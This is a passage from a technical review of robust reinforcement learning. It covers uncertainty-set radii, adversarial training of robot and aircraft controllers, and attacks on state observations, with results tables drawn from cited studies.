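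An urn example introduces the idea. A player draws 50 balls with replacement, guesses the share of black balls, and loses the square of the error. The player may shift the guess from the observed share toward one half. To do as well as possible in the worst case over all possible shares, the player should move the guess about 13 percent of the way. If all shares are equally likely, the player should move it about 4 percent.

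Blesch and Eisenhauer's main study adapts John Rust's 1987 model of Harold Zurcher, who managed the maintenance of a bus fleet. Each month, the manager either replaces a bus's engine at a fixed cost or does basic maintenance, which costs more as mileage accumulates. He doesn't know how far the bus will travel in a month. They put a Kullback-Leibler ball around the observed frequencies of monthly mileages and choose its radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with approximate probability ω. With three possible monthly mileages and n observations, the radius is −ln(1 − ω)/n. Setting ω = 0 makes the radius zero, which gives the ordinary policy.

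The robust policies keep old engines longer, which may not look careful to an outsider. At 75,000 miles, the ordinary policy chooses maintenance over replacement with probability 25 percent, compared with 43 percent for the policy with ω = 0.95. The adversary makes buses travel further, so a new engine wears out sooner and replacing the old one is less worthwhile.

When the simulated mileage followed the worst distribution in the 95 percent set, the ordinary policy performed about 14 percent worse than its model predicted. But the policy built for that set outperformed the ordinary one only when the mileage followed the worst distribution in a set with ω of about 0.5 or more. The policy built for ω = 0.5 outperformed it starting at ω of about 0.2.

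To choose ω before seeing any data, Blesch and Eisenhauer took a grid of possible true distributions and drew 100 datasets of 55 observations from each. They then compared values of ω by three criteria:

| Criterion | Best ω | Radius for n = 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum performance over the true distributions (maximin) | 0.36 | 0.008 |
| Smallest maximum shortfall from the best possible performance (minimax regret) | 0.1 | 0.002 |
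| Highest average, with all distributions equally likely | 0 | 0 |

The usual choice, ω = 0.95, gives a radius of 0.054. Even a designer who cares only about the worst true distribution should therefore use a radius about one seventh as large. The uncertainty set protects against the worst distribution compatible with one dataset, while the maximin criterion in the table also accounts for how the data depend on the true distribution. If the true distribution is extreme, most datasets will reflect that, and the ordinary policy will adjust without an adversary.

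These values of ω are specific to the setup. Blesch and Eisenhauer raised the maintenance and replacement costs above Rust's estimates because uncertainty about mileage had little effect on decisions at the original costs. They also used a rectangular set, although a single mileage distribution applied at every level of wear. The extra pessimism of that set may be one reason small values of ω did best.

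### When a small radius raises the return

The price of robustness is the difference in return between the ordinary and robust policies under the nominal kernel, where the ordinary policy is best by definition. When that kernel is an estimate, the true kernel differs from it, and a robust policy may achieve a higher return than the ordinary one under the true kernel.

Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, therefore measure performance loss differently, as the extra cost compared with a controller designed for the true distribution. Their simulated system has known linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, and only the distribution of its 14 noise variables is unknown. The designer puts a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around a sample of past noise and minimizes the worst expected cost over the distributions in that ball.

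In such a system, the expected cost depends on the noise only through its covariance matrix, and a Wasserstein ball limits how much that matrix can change. If the ball contains the true distribution, Martin and Belgioioso prove that the extra cost is at most a fraction

2ρ(2β + ρ)/λ

of the best possible cost, where β² is the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the true one. In their simulation the true noise variables are independent with variance 1, so λ is 1 and β is close to 1 for a large sample. The bound is then about 4 percent at ρ = 0.01, 42 percent at 0.1 and 600 percent at 1. It grows in proportion to ρ at first and to ρ² later. The amount of data needed to guarantee that the ball contains the truth grows very fast as the ball shrinks. With 14 noise variables, halving a small radius requires 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as many samples.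 The bound often held in the simulation even when the ball missed the true distribution.

With 50 or 100 samples, increasing the radius from almost zero initially lowered the true cost by offsetting errors in the estimated distribution. With larger samples, up to 50,000, there was little error to offset, so a larger radius only raised the cost. At large radii, all the controllers had about the same cost regardless of sample size.

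Other control studies found the same benefit from a moderate radius. In *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025), several controllers performed better on new data as the radius grew, then worse. According to the paper, the best radius can't be computed in practice because it depends on the unknown true distribution. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025) reports that raising the radius up to a tuned value lowered long-run cost across different training datasets. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the best radius was larger when noise at test time was stronger.

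Results on financial data are less consistent. Neufeld, Sester and Šikić (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes Under Model Uncertainty*, trained neural networks to trade five technology stocks on prices from 2010 to September 2018. They tested the strategies on three later periods, when the market was falling, volatile and rising, respectively. The reward was either profit alone or profit minus a penalty for variance. The table shows total profit in each period for Wasserstein sets of different radii.

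| Radius | Falling | Volatile | Rising | Falling, with penalty | Volatile, with penalty | Rising, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.035 | −0.320 | 0.846 | −0.565 | −0.267 | 0.418 |
| 0.01 | 0.222 | −0.086 | −0.161 | −0.198 | −0.027 | 1.467 |
| 0.05 | 0.081 | −0.128 | 0.359 | −0.550 | 0.344 | 0.686 |
| 0.1 | −0.155 | −0.109 | 0.088 | −0.308 | 0.246 | 0.356 |
| 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.001 | −0.017 | −0.007 | 0.003 | 0.025 |

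At the largest radius, the strategy traded so cautiously that it neither made nor lost much in any market. A second kind of set, built from normal distributions, had the same effect at its largest radius. With every positive radius, the strategy did better than the ordinary one in the falling and volatile markets, though the improvement in the falling market was tiny at a radius of 0.05 with the penalty.

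Neufeld and colleagues recommend an intermediate radius, such as 0.05. They describe the ordinary strategy as the most profitable in the rising market, which resembled the training data. That is true without the variance penalty, but with the penalty, a radius of 0.01 earned more than three times as much as the ordinary strategy. Profits also rise and fall irregularly from one radius to the next, and each test period covers 100 trading days or fewer. The table is good evidence that a large radius suppresses trading, but weak evidence for any particular smaller radius. The study did not compute worst-case returns, so it cannot show what guarantee a large radius provided in return for the lost profit.

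### When the price is slight

Robustness sacrifices little performance when some policy is almost as good as the ordinary one in the nominal model and much better in other models. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) gives an example with a choice between going left and going right. Going left is optimal in the nominal model but does much worse in a similar model, where going right is optimal. Going right loses at most a small amount ε in the nominal model.

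*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) uses a game that seems to work similarly. Four agents each choose a safe or a risky action. If a fraction f of them take the risk, the group falls into a trap with probability (0.6 + σ)f, where σ is zero in the nominal model. Otherwise, the expected reward rises with f. The experiment trained agents with total variation radii from 0 to 0.5 and tested them at σ = 0 and σ = 0.4.

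As the radius rose from 0 to 0.2, the average nominal return fell from 0.366 to 0.338, while the return at σ = 0.4 rose from 0.037 to 0.254. Larger radii changed little. The nominal loss could be due to chance, since each average covers only 150 test episodes with widely varying returns.

The rules of the game suggest why robust training reduced nominal return so little. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the expected return is f(1 − (0.6 + σ)f), where f is the fraction of agents taking the risk. When all four agents take it, the return is 0.40 in the nominal model and zero at σ = 0.4. When two take it, the returns are 0.35 and 0.25 respectively. These figures are close to the measured returns, so training with a positive radius probably moved the group from almost everyone taking the risk to about half. Three risk-takers would get 0.41 and 0.19, which is better than four in both conditions. The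 agents trained without robustness were therefore probably not playing the best nominal policy, and part of the improvement at σ = 0.4 required no loss of nominal return.

### How far the results generalize

The sets in the exact experiments are not very broad. A Hoeffding bound on each probability requires about 555 recorded transitions for every state and action of the ten-state machine to justify a radius of 0.09 at 95 percent confidence. Smaller datasets need larger radii, for which Goyal and Grand-Clement report no results. In their patient problem, robustness already reduces performance by 10 percent at a radius of 0.09.

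The researchers also chose the nominal models, and a different choice can considerably change the performance lost to caution. In the game with four agents, if the trap probability in the nominal model were 0.3f instead of 0.6f, four risk-takers would earn 0.70 and two would earn 0.43. The same caution would then reduce performance by 0.27 instead of 0.05.

In larger problems, researchers usually can't compute the exact worst-case return. They can still measure how much return the robust policy gives up when there are no disturbances by running it and the standard one in the undisturbed simulator. But they can only estimate its gain under disturbances from the ones they have tried, and a stronger disturbance might lower the robust policy's return further.

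## Training against an adversary that pushes the system or alters its actions

The exact methods described so far store a value for every state and find the worst transition probabilities for each one. A walking robot has too many states for that. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner often used as a test, has a state of 17 joint angles and velocities, and a grid with just ten values for each would have 10¹⁷ cells. Instead of storing a value for every state, adversarial training uses a second learner to look for the worst case. This can work because an adversary that minimizes a fixed policy's return faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so a reinforcement learner can search for harmful disturbances by trial and error, just as it searches for good actions.

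A trained adversary may not find the most harmful disturbance, so a policy's return against it can be higher than the true worst-case return.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) extended Morimoto and Doya's idea of a learned opponent to neural networks and called the method RARL. They observed that a modelling error acts like an extra force. For example, if the floor has more friction than the simulator assumes, the effect resembles a force at the foot that opposes its motion. They therefore trained one network, the protagonist, to control the robot and another, the adversary, to push it, instead of listing every parameter that might be wrong.

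At each step both players observe the state s. The protagonist chooses motor commands a, and the adversary simultaneously chooses forces w. The simulator computes the next state from s, a and w. The protagonist receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, which makes the game zero-sum. Training alternates between the players:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run the two together, and update the protagonist to raise its reward. Repeat for a set number of rounds.
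2. Hold the protagonist fixed, run the two together again, and update the adversary to lower that reward.
3. Return to step 1. Pinto and colleagues did this 100 times for the easiest task and 500 times for the others.

Some of the adversary's tactics were easy to interpret. When the cart stood still with its pole tilting, the adversary pushed the pole further in that direction. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to stay under the pole.

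For each robot, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 without an adversary. The table gives the average reward of the best policy of each kind when nothing disturbed the robot.

| Robot | Where the adversary pushed | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Center of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Center of the body | 358 | 354 |
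| Hopper (one leg) | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL raised the undisturbed reward by 7 percent on HalfCheetah and 8 percent on Walker2d, and lowered it by about 1 percent on Swimmer and Hopper. The gains suggest that ordinary training had not found the best policy for the undisturbed task, and that the adversary also helped the protagonist learn.

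The main tests changed the robot's mass or the friction of the floor after training. Hopper, for instance, trained with a torso mass of 3.53 and was then tested with lighter and heavier torsos. Pinto and colleagues reported that RARL's policies kept more of their reward for most combinations of mass and friction. Later researchers repeated such tests with a different adversary and found much less benefit from training against a single adversary.

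### Taking over the action

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, designed adversaries that need no access to the robot's body or the simulator's physics. They act only through the protagonist's own actions, in one of two ways. In the probabilistic version, the adversary takes over with probability α and executes an action ā of its choice. Otherwise the protagonist's action a goes ahead. In the noisy version, the system always executes a blend of the two,

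(1 − α)a + αā.

With α = 0.1 and commands between −1 and 1, the blend differs from the protagonist's command by at most 0.2. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to a sudden push and the noisy version to a steady force, such as the extra weight of a heavier robot.

In the probabilistic version, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. The most harmful substitute action in a given state is the same whatever the protagonist intended, so the protagonist gains nothing by randomizing. In the noisy version, randomizing can help. Suppose a robot can move either way along a line, and its reward is the distance it covers from its starting point. If it always commands a move of 1 and α is 0.1, the adversary can reduce the distance to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it tosses a coin to choose between 1 and −1, any push that shortens one move lengthens the other equally, so it covers 0.9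 on average.

For problems small enough to solve exactly, Tessler and colleagues prove that a form of alternating training converges in the probabilistic version. In each round, the protagonist finds its best policy against the current adversary, and the adversary then moves a fraction η of the way toward a more harmful policy. Each round multiplies the error by at most 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.9, that factor is 0.9 when η = 1 and 0.99 when η = 0.1. The proof does not cover neural networks, and Tessler and colleagues call the method a heuristic in that case.

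The experiments on other robots reused the settings tuned on Hopper. The probabilistic version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while the noisy version showed no clear pattern. On most robots, both versions outperformed ordinary training, with and without disturbances. But on the pole-balancing task, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because an adversary with that much control makes balancing impossible.

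### The uncertainty set behind the adversary

Tessler and colleagues consider it a major advantage that the designer supplies only the number α and no uncertainty set. As they show, however, α defines a set implicitly. When the adversary takes over with probability α, the next state follows the distribution

(1 − α)P(s, a, s′) + αP(s, ā, s′),

and every choice of ā gives another kernel. (The rewards vary in the same way.) The result resembles the contamination sets that shortened the planning horizon in an earlier section, except that the harmful part must come from an action available in that state. The set is rectangular because the adversary chooses ā separately in each state.

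In the three-state example, the estimated probability of reaching the good state is 0.8 for action a₁ and 0.2 for a₂. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.3 for a₁ and 0.7 for a₂. No value of α can produce this reversal, because the substitute action adds the same amount to both probabilities, so a₁ remains more likely to succeed in the model. The protagonist would therefore still choose a₁ for every α below 1.

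An adversary that applies forces has an uncertainty set too. It contains the kernel that results from each way of pushing within the force limit. The limit acts as the radius, and the points of contact help to determine the shape. If Hopper's torso becomes 10 percent heavier, its weight rises by about 3.5 newtons. An adversary could imitate the added weight by pressing down on the torso, but RARL's adversary for Hopper pushes on the foot, where the same force has a different effect. At the same time, the set includes disturbances that no heavier torso could cause, such as a push that reverses direction at every step. (Time-limited adversaries, which a later section covers, rule out some of these.)

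According to Pinto and colleagues, raising the limit on the adversary's force makes training concentrate on worse outcomes, and an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from succeeding. A high force limit can therefore make a policy overly conservative, just as a wide ball of transition probabilities can. An excessive force limit is harder to notice, because the designer has never written out which transition probabilities it allows.

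### Fitting the policy to one opponent

The protagonist learns to handle a disturbance in the set only if the adversary applies it or something similar. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north in a given state, the robot learns to push back against it and may lose its balance when the wind stops. Making the wind random at every step helps little, because the gusts cancel on average. The robot needs to be ready for a strong, steady wind from either side, and a single adversary of the usual kind can't represent both possibilities.

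To test for this problem, they trained several protagonists on Hopper, each with its own adversary, and then swapped the adversaries. Each protagonist did well against the adversary it had trained with and far worse against the others, although all the adversaries were subject to the same limit. A high reward at the end of training was therefore a poor sign of robustness.

Vinitsky and colleagues' remedy is to train the protagonist against a population of adversaries. The program picks one at random at the start of each episode, and each adversary learns only from the episodes in which it took part. If the protagonist overfits to one adversary, another can exploit the weakness. Protagonists trained with three adversaries still performed well when the researchers swapped the opponents. The next table shows the protagonists' average rewards over ten training runs in two further tests. One test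 scaled the torso's mass and all friction up or down, and the other changed the friction of individual body parts.

| Robot and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and friction | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, individual parts | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah, mass and friction | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| HalfCheetah, individual parts | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
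| Ant (four legs), mass and friction | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
| Ant, individual parts | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

A single adversary made almost no difference to HalfCheetah, and it lowered Hopper's reward in the first test. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL did better in 2017 because its designers chose the points of contact by hand, whereas the adversary in the later experiments added noise to the motor commands. Training against a population of adversaries helped Hopper greatly and HalfCheetah moderately. It improved Ant's results by less than 2 percent in the first test, and five adversaries were no better than one in the second. Hopper's improvement on individual parts stopped at about three adversaries, possibly because each adversary in a larger population gets less training.

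*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the worst case over several trained adversaries is the same as the worst case over one. Using several improves the chance of finding that worst case. For a fixed policy, if one in ten randomly drawn adversaries came close enough to the worst case, 29 draws would include at least one of them with 95 percent probability. With neural networks the fraction is probably far smaller, so the adversaries have to be trained rather than just drawn at random.

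Dong and colleagues object that averaging over a population of adversaries gives weak ones as much weight as strong ones. But if the adversary's limits allow physically impossible conditions, training against only the worst adversary could make a helicopter controller, for example, perform worse in real flight. Their method, ROLAH, therefore trains the protagonist on its average return against the k most harmful adversaries.

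They tested each finished policy by freezing it and training a new adversary against it. *UACER* (2025), which estimates returns with several networks, uses the same test.

In Dong and colleagues' tests on Hopper, the normalized return against the new adversary was 0.42 for ordinary training, 0.54 for RARL, 0.70 for a population of adversaries and 0.84 for ROLAH. On Walker2d, training with a population did no better than ordinary training against the new adversary (0.34 and 0.36), and its undisturbed return was half that of ordinary training. ROLAH reached 0.68 and kept its undisturbed return, although results varied widely between runs.

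### Cycles and fictitious play

Two learners that keep reacting to each other may never settle. Suppose the protagonist controls a number x and tries to raise the payoff xy, while the adversary controls y and tries to lower it. Neither player can gain by moving away from x = y = 0. But from any other starting point, a positive x leads the adversary to lower y, a negative y leads the protagonist to lower x, a negative x leads the adversary to raise y, and a positive y leads the protagonist to raise x again. If they take turns and each moves by 0.1 times the slope of the payoff, they complete a loop about every 63 rounds and never converge to zero. If they move simultaneously, they spiral outward.

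Neural networks make the payoff far more irregular than this. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) lists instability among RARL's unsolved problems and notes that it can occur even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

Over a full loop, x and y each average zero, which is the solution. Fictitious play uses this by having a player respond to the opponent's past behavior as well as its latest move. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schott, Hajri and Lamprier, 2021) describes a version in which the adversary has two models. One learns the most harmful disturbance for the current protagonist, and the other learns to imitate the average of the first one's behavior so far. The protagonist trains against both. If the wind has switched between north and south during training, the robot keeps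 encountering both winds and has to remember how to handle each.

The adversary can also receive a partly cooperative reward that favors small disturbances. Schott and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which fictitious play with this reward produced more robust policies than RARL. Their own method replaces the trained adversary with the critic, the network that estimates the value of each state. It shifts the state a fixed distance in the direction in which that estimate falls fastest. This avoids training an opponent, but it requires a simulator that can move the system to the shifted state, and the attack's effectiveness depends on the accuracy of the critic's estimates.

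### An adversary that makes the task impossible

Making a robot fail is often easier than making it succeed, so the adversary may improve faster than the protagonist. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu et al., 2022) demonstrated this in a driving simulation. The protagonist had to merge onto a highway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car accelerated. The adversary received three updates for each of the protagonist's. After about 20 iterations, the adversary had learned to block the lane completely. The protagonist's reward then stayed at the lowest possible level for the rest of training, and it learned only to drive into the end of the ramp.

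Huang and colleagues changed the adversary's goal so that an impossible task no longer pays. Their adversary maximizes

−αR + (1 − α)V*,

where R is the protagonist's return and V* is the best return that any policy could achieve under the same disturbance. They estimate V* by training a third policy. At α = 1 this is the zero-sum adversary. At α = 0.5 the adversary maximizes the protagonist's regret, V* − R. Suppose that every policy gets 0 when the other car blocks the lane, but that when it merely drives aggressively, the protagonist gets 3 and the best policy would get 8. A zero-sum adversary blocks the lane, because 0 is less than 3. An adversary that maximizes regret drives aggressively, because the regret is then 5 instead of 0.

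They also changed how the protagonist learns. In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, one player commits to a policy and the other replies, as the planner and the adversary do in a robust MDP. An ordinary gradient step treats the adversary as fixed, while the leader's step includes the change in the adversary's best reply:

df/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + (dψ/dθ)(∂f/∂ψ).

Here f is the protagonist's return, and θ and ψ are the parameters of the protagonist and adversary. In the xy game with y between −1 and 1, the best reply always leaves the leader with a payoff of −|x|, so the leader moves x straight toward zero instead of circling it. The extra term needs second derivatives, and computing them takes time proportional to the square of the number of parameters.

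On the highway, the new protagonist learned to merge, then move immediately to the far lane, and it coped with a wide range of aggressiveness in the other car. That experiment changed both the goal and the learning rule. In a second task, a lunar lander with delayed commands, Huang and colleagues kept α at 0.5 and changed only the learning rule. The leader's rule made training more stable and reduced the variation in performance. When they varied α, values of 0.4 and 0.5 produced robust landers, 0 produced a fragile one, and 0.6 and 1 produced overly conservative ones.

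### The cost-to-disturbance ratio

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, restrain the adversary by making large disturbances count against it. Their method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), measures performance as a cost c that the protagonist minimizes and the adversary maximizes. The objective is

J = J₁/J₂ = E[ Σ γᵏcₖ₊₁ ] / E[ Σ γᵏ‖wₖ‖² ],

the expected discounted cost divided by the expected discounted squared size of the disturbance w. H-infinity control uses a similar ratio but takes its largest value over all disturbances. CoDRA evaluates the ratio only for the current adversary, so, as Lee and Lee point out, it carries no formal H-infinity guarantee.

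Suppose a single push of 1 leads to a cost of 3 and a push of 2 to a cost of 7. A zero-sum adversary chooses the push of 2. CoDRA's adversary divides each cost by the square of the push, which gives 3/1 = 3 and 7/4 = 1.75, so it chooses the push of 1. It would choose the push of 2 only if doubling the push more than quadrupled the cost, for example if the larger push knocked the pendulum over and raised the cost to 15.

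Lee and Lee take the logarithm of J for training. The adversary follows the gradient ∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂, and the protagonist follows −∇J₁/J₁. The protagonist's update points in the same direction as it would without the ratio, so CoDRA affects the protagonist only by changing the disturbances it meets.

As written, the ratio J grows without limit as the push shrinks to zero, because some cost remains even without a disturbance. The adversary could therefore score arbitrarily high by barely pushing. The program adds 1 to each denominator in the updates to keep them away from zero, which in effect changes the objective to (J₁ + 1)/(J₂ + 1) and fixes this problem. If the undisturbed cost is 0.5, pushes of 0, 1 and 2 then score 1.5, 2 and 1.6, so the adversary still chooses 1.

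The harder of Lee and Lee's two tasks is to balance a double pendulum, two linked poles on a cart. An episode ends with a penalty if the poles fall. During training, the adversary could push the upper pole with a force of up to 5. For the tests, Lee and Lee replaced the adversary with constant forces from 0 to 6 and averaged the results over 20 training runs per method. CoDRA had the lowest cost at every force level. At a force of 4, its cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL, the next best. The poles fell in 8 percent of CoDRA's episodes at that force, and in 54 to 100 percent of episodes for the five main alternatives. At a force of 6, outside the training range, CoDRA's cost was 7.29 and RARL's was 8.01, but the difference was only marginally statistically significant.

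Lee and Lee also halved or doubled the mass of each pole, which they had not done when training CoDRA. CoDRA had the lowest cost in 8 of the 9 mass settings. In the other, with a light lower pole and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic method.

Part of this advantage may come from better training in general. With no force applied, CoDRA's cost was 0.08, about a thirtieth of the cost after ordinary training, so ordinary training had not come close to the best policy for the undisturbed system in the 100,000 steps allowed. A controller trained with random pushes instead of a learned adversary was the best of the alternatives at forces up to 2, and its average cost over the nine mass settings was statistically indistinguishable from CoDRA's.

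CoDRA's advantage was smaller on the milder task, which has a single pole and does not end the episode when the pole falls. The adversary's limit on that task was 2.5. The table gives average costs, so lower is better.

| Training method | No force | Force of 6 | Worst mass setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses (domain randomization) | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
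| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Action-robust, probabilistic | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Action-robust, noisy | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

CoDRA was not the best in any column. Its undisturbed cost was three times that of ordinary training, compared with about 7 and 13 times for the two action-robust methods. Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most where an unrestrained adversary would do the most damage. Both results fit that explanation, but two pendulum tasks are too few to establish it.

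### An aircraft with uncertain aerodynamics

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) applied RARL to a simulated 4.9-kilogram aircraft that has to follow a looping path in wind. Their adversary changes six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments on the aircraft. They used flight data to limit how far each coefficient can move from its nominal value and how much it can change in one time step. Unlike in the robot studies, the uncertainty set is explicit and based on measurements.

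The experiment compared adversarial training with training under random changes within the same limits. For fairness, every policy was tested against an adversary trained on a separate, conventional controller. The table shows averages over four policies per row, with 1,000 simulated flights each.

| Changes during training | Iterations | Mean path error (m) | Maximum path error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
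| Random | 100 | 4.76 | 8.50 |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 | 8.81 |
| Adversarial | 100 | 5.83 | 10.85 |
| Adversarial | 500 | 4.21 | 6.46 |

After 100 iterations the adversarially trained policies were the worst, probably because they had not yet converged against an opponent that was also learning. After 500 they were the best, and their largest errors had fallen the most. Training longer with random changes did not produce the same improvement. A designer with limited computing power might still do better with random changes, especially since adversarial training needs extra simulations to update the opponent.

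Marquis and colleagues then trained one policy for 1,000 iterations. Under adversarial changes, its mean path error was 2.77 meters, compared with 5.96 meters for the conventional controller. Under random changes, the errors were 2.29 and 4.98 meters, respectively. In an example flight, the adversary mostly held the coefficients at their limits, so the limits taken from flight data largely determined what the policy had to withstand. All of these flights were simulated, and Marquis and colleagues leave tests on the real aircraft to future work.

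## Attacks on observations and reliance on the attacks used in training

The adversaries in the previous section pushed the robot or changed its actions, but the policy always observed the true state. An adversary can instead falsify the observation, so that the policy chooses an action for a state the robot is not in.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model attacks on observations with a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a set B(s) of readings that the adversary may show the policy when the true state is s. At each step the adversary picks a reading s̃ from B(s), and the policy chooses action a with probability π(s̃, a). The next state depends on the true state s and the action a, under the unchanged transition kernel. B(s) is usually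 an L∞ ball, so every component of the reading may be off by up to ε at once.

For a fixed policy, the worst-case values satisfy a Bellman equation with a minimum over readings,

v(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(s̃, a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ],

and repeated updates converge to them. The attacker's power depends on the policy. If the policy acts in the same way for every reading in B(s), no choice of reading does any harm. Nothing similar happens in a robust MDP, where the uncertainty set stays the same whatever the planner does.

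### Why no policy may be best in every state

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating one, because the policy must respond to a reading the same way whichever true state produced it. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in a ring. In each state the policy can stay or move on to the next. It earns 1 for leaving S₁ or for staying in S₂ or S₃, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99 and correct readings, the best policy earns 100 from every state.

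Suppose the adversary can now report any state as any other. It reports S₂ when the system is in S₁, so the policy stays in S₁, and reports S₁ when the system is in S₂ or S₃, so the policy moves on. The policy earns nothing. The table shows how much three other policies are guaranteed to earn.

| Policy | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
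| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

To guarantee 100 from S₂, a policy must stay regardless of the reading it receives. It then earns nothing from S₁, where the coin toss guarantees 50. So no policy that depends only on the current reading is best from every starting state. The earlier example had the same difficulty because one unknown number linked states X and Y, whereas here the policy's own response links S₁ and S₂.

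### Partial observability and memory

A policy that receives false readings is much like one that sees only part of the state, since several true states may produce the same reading. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove that if the attacker is fixed, the policy faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each true state produces each reading with a fixed probability. In the full problem, these probabilities are not fixed, because the attacker adapts the readings to the policy.

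The best policy under partial observability usually depends on past readings and actions. Suppose a position sensor can be off by up to 0.1, and a robot that has not moved gets readings of 5.00 and 5.15. The first puts its position between 4.90 and 5.10, and the second puts it between 5.05 and 5.25. Together they narrow it to between 5.05 and 5.10.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a goal and several traps. An attacker that could shift the reported position by one square repeatedly sent an ordinary policy into traps. A policy with eight memory states, computed for that attacker, earned almost the full reward. Computing such a policy exactly is feasible only for small problems, so for robots the researchers used an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next.

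### A penalty on changes in the policy's output

Since the attacker can do nothing to a policy that responds identically across B(s), one defence is to train the policy to respond similarly. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities for a true state and for any reading in its ball. The 2020 paper proves that the loss under the worst attack is at most a constant times D. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct the constant, which becomes

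2r_max/(1 − γ)²,

where r_max is the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is 20,000, while no policy can lose more than 100. The bound therefore means something only if D is below 0.005. It is a reason to keep D small, but it seldom guarantees a useful return.

The defence subtracts a smoothness penalty from the training objective. For a policy that draws each motor command i from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ(s) and standard deviation σᵢ, the penalty in state s is

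½ max over s̃ in B(s) of Σᵢ (μᵢ(s̃) − μᵢ(s))²/σᵢ².

Suppose a single command has σ = 0.5 and readings can be off by 0.1. If the mean command changes by 2 per unit of the reading, the attacker can shift it by 0.2, and the penalty is 0.08. If it changes by 10 per unit, the penalty is 2. The training program estimates the maximum penalty either by a gradient search with added noise or by computing an upper bound on how far the network's output can move.

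Earlier defences falsified readings during ordinary training, with poor results. On Hopper, doing so in half of the training steps reduced the undisturbed return from 3,168 to 174. With the smoothness penalty, Zhang and colleagues obtained undisturbed returns of 3,523 and 3,704, depending on how they computed the maximum. But a strong penalty lowers the return, because the smoothest possible policy ignores its readings altogether. In the 2021 experiments, the largest penalty weight reduced Hopper's undisturbed return to 1,436.

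### From simple attacks to learned ones

The first tests of the penalty used hand-designed attacks. The critic attack changes the reading in the direction that most lowers an estimate of the policy's future reward. The action-change attack selects the reading that changes the action most, whether or not the change does harm. Robust Sarsa, also from the 2020 paper, first learns a separate estimate of each action's long-run value, then uses it to choose the reading.

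In 2021, Zhang and colleagues instead froze the policy and trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, so the attacker could learn to do little harm at first in order to do more later. The table compares average returns under the different attacks, with the same ε for all attacks on a given robot.

| Robot and policy | Undisturbed | Random | Critic | Action change | Robust Sarsa | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
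| Hopper, ordinary | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper, penalty | 3,705 | 2,710 | 3,789 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d, ordinary | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
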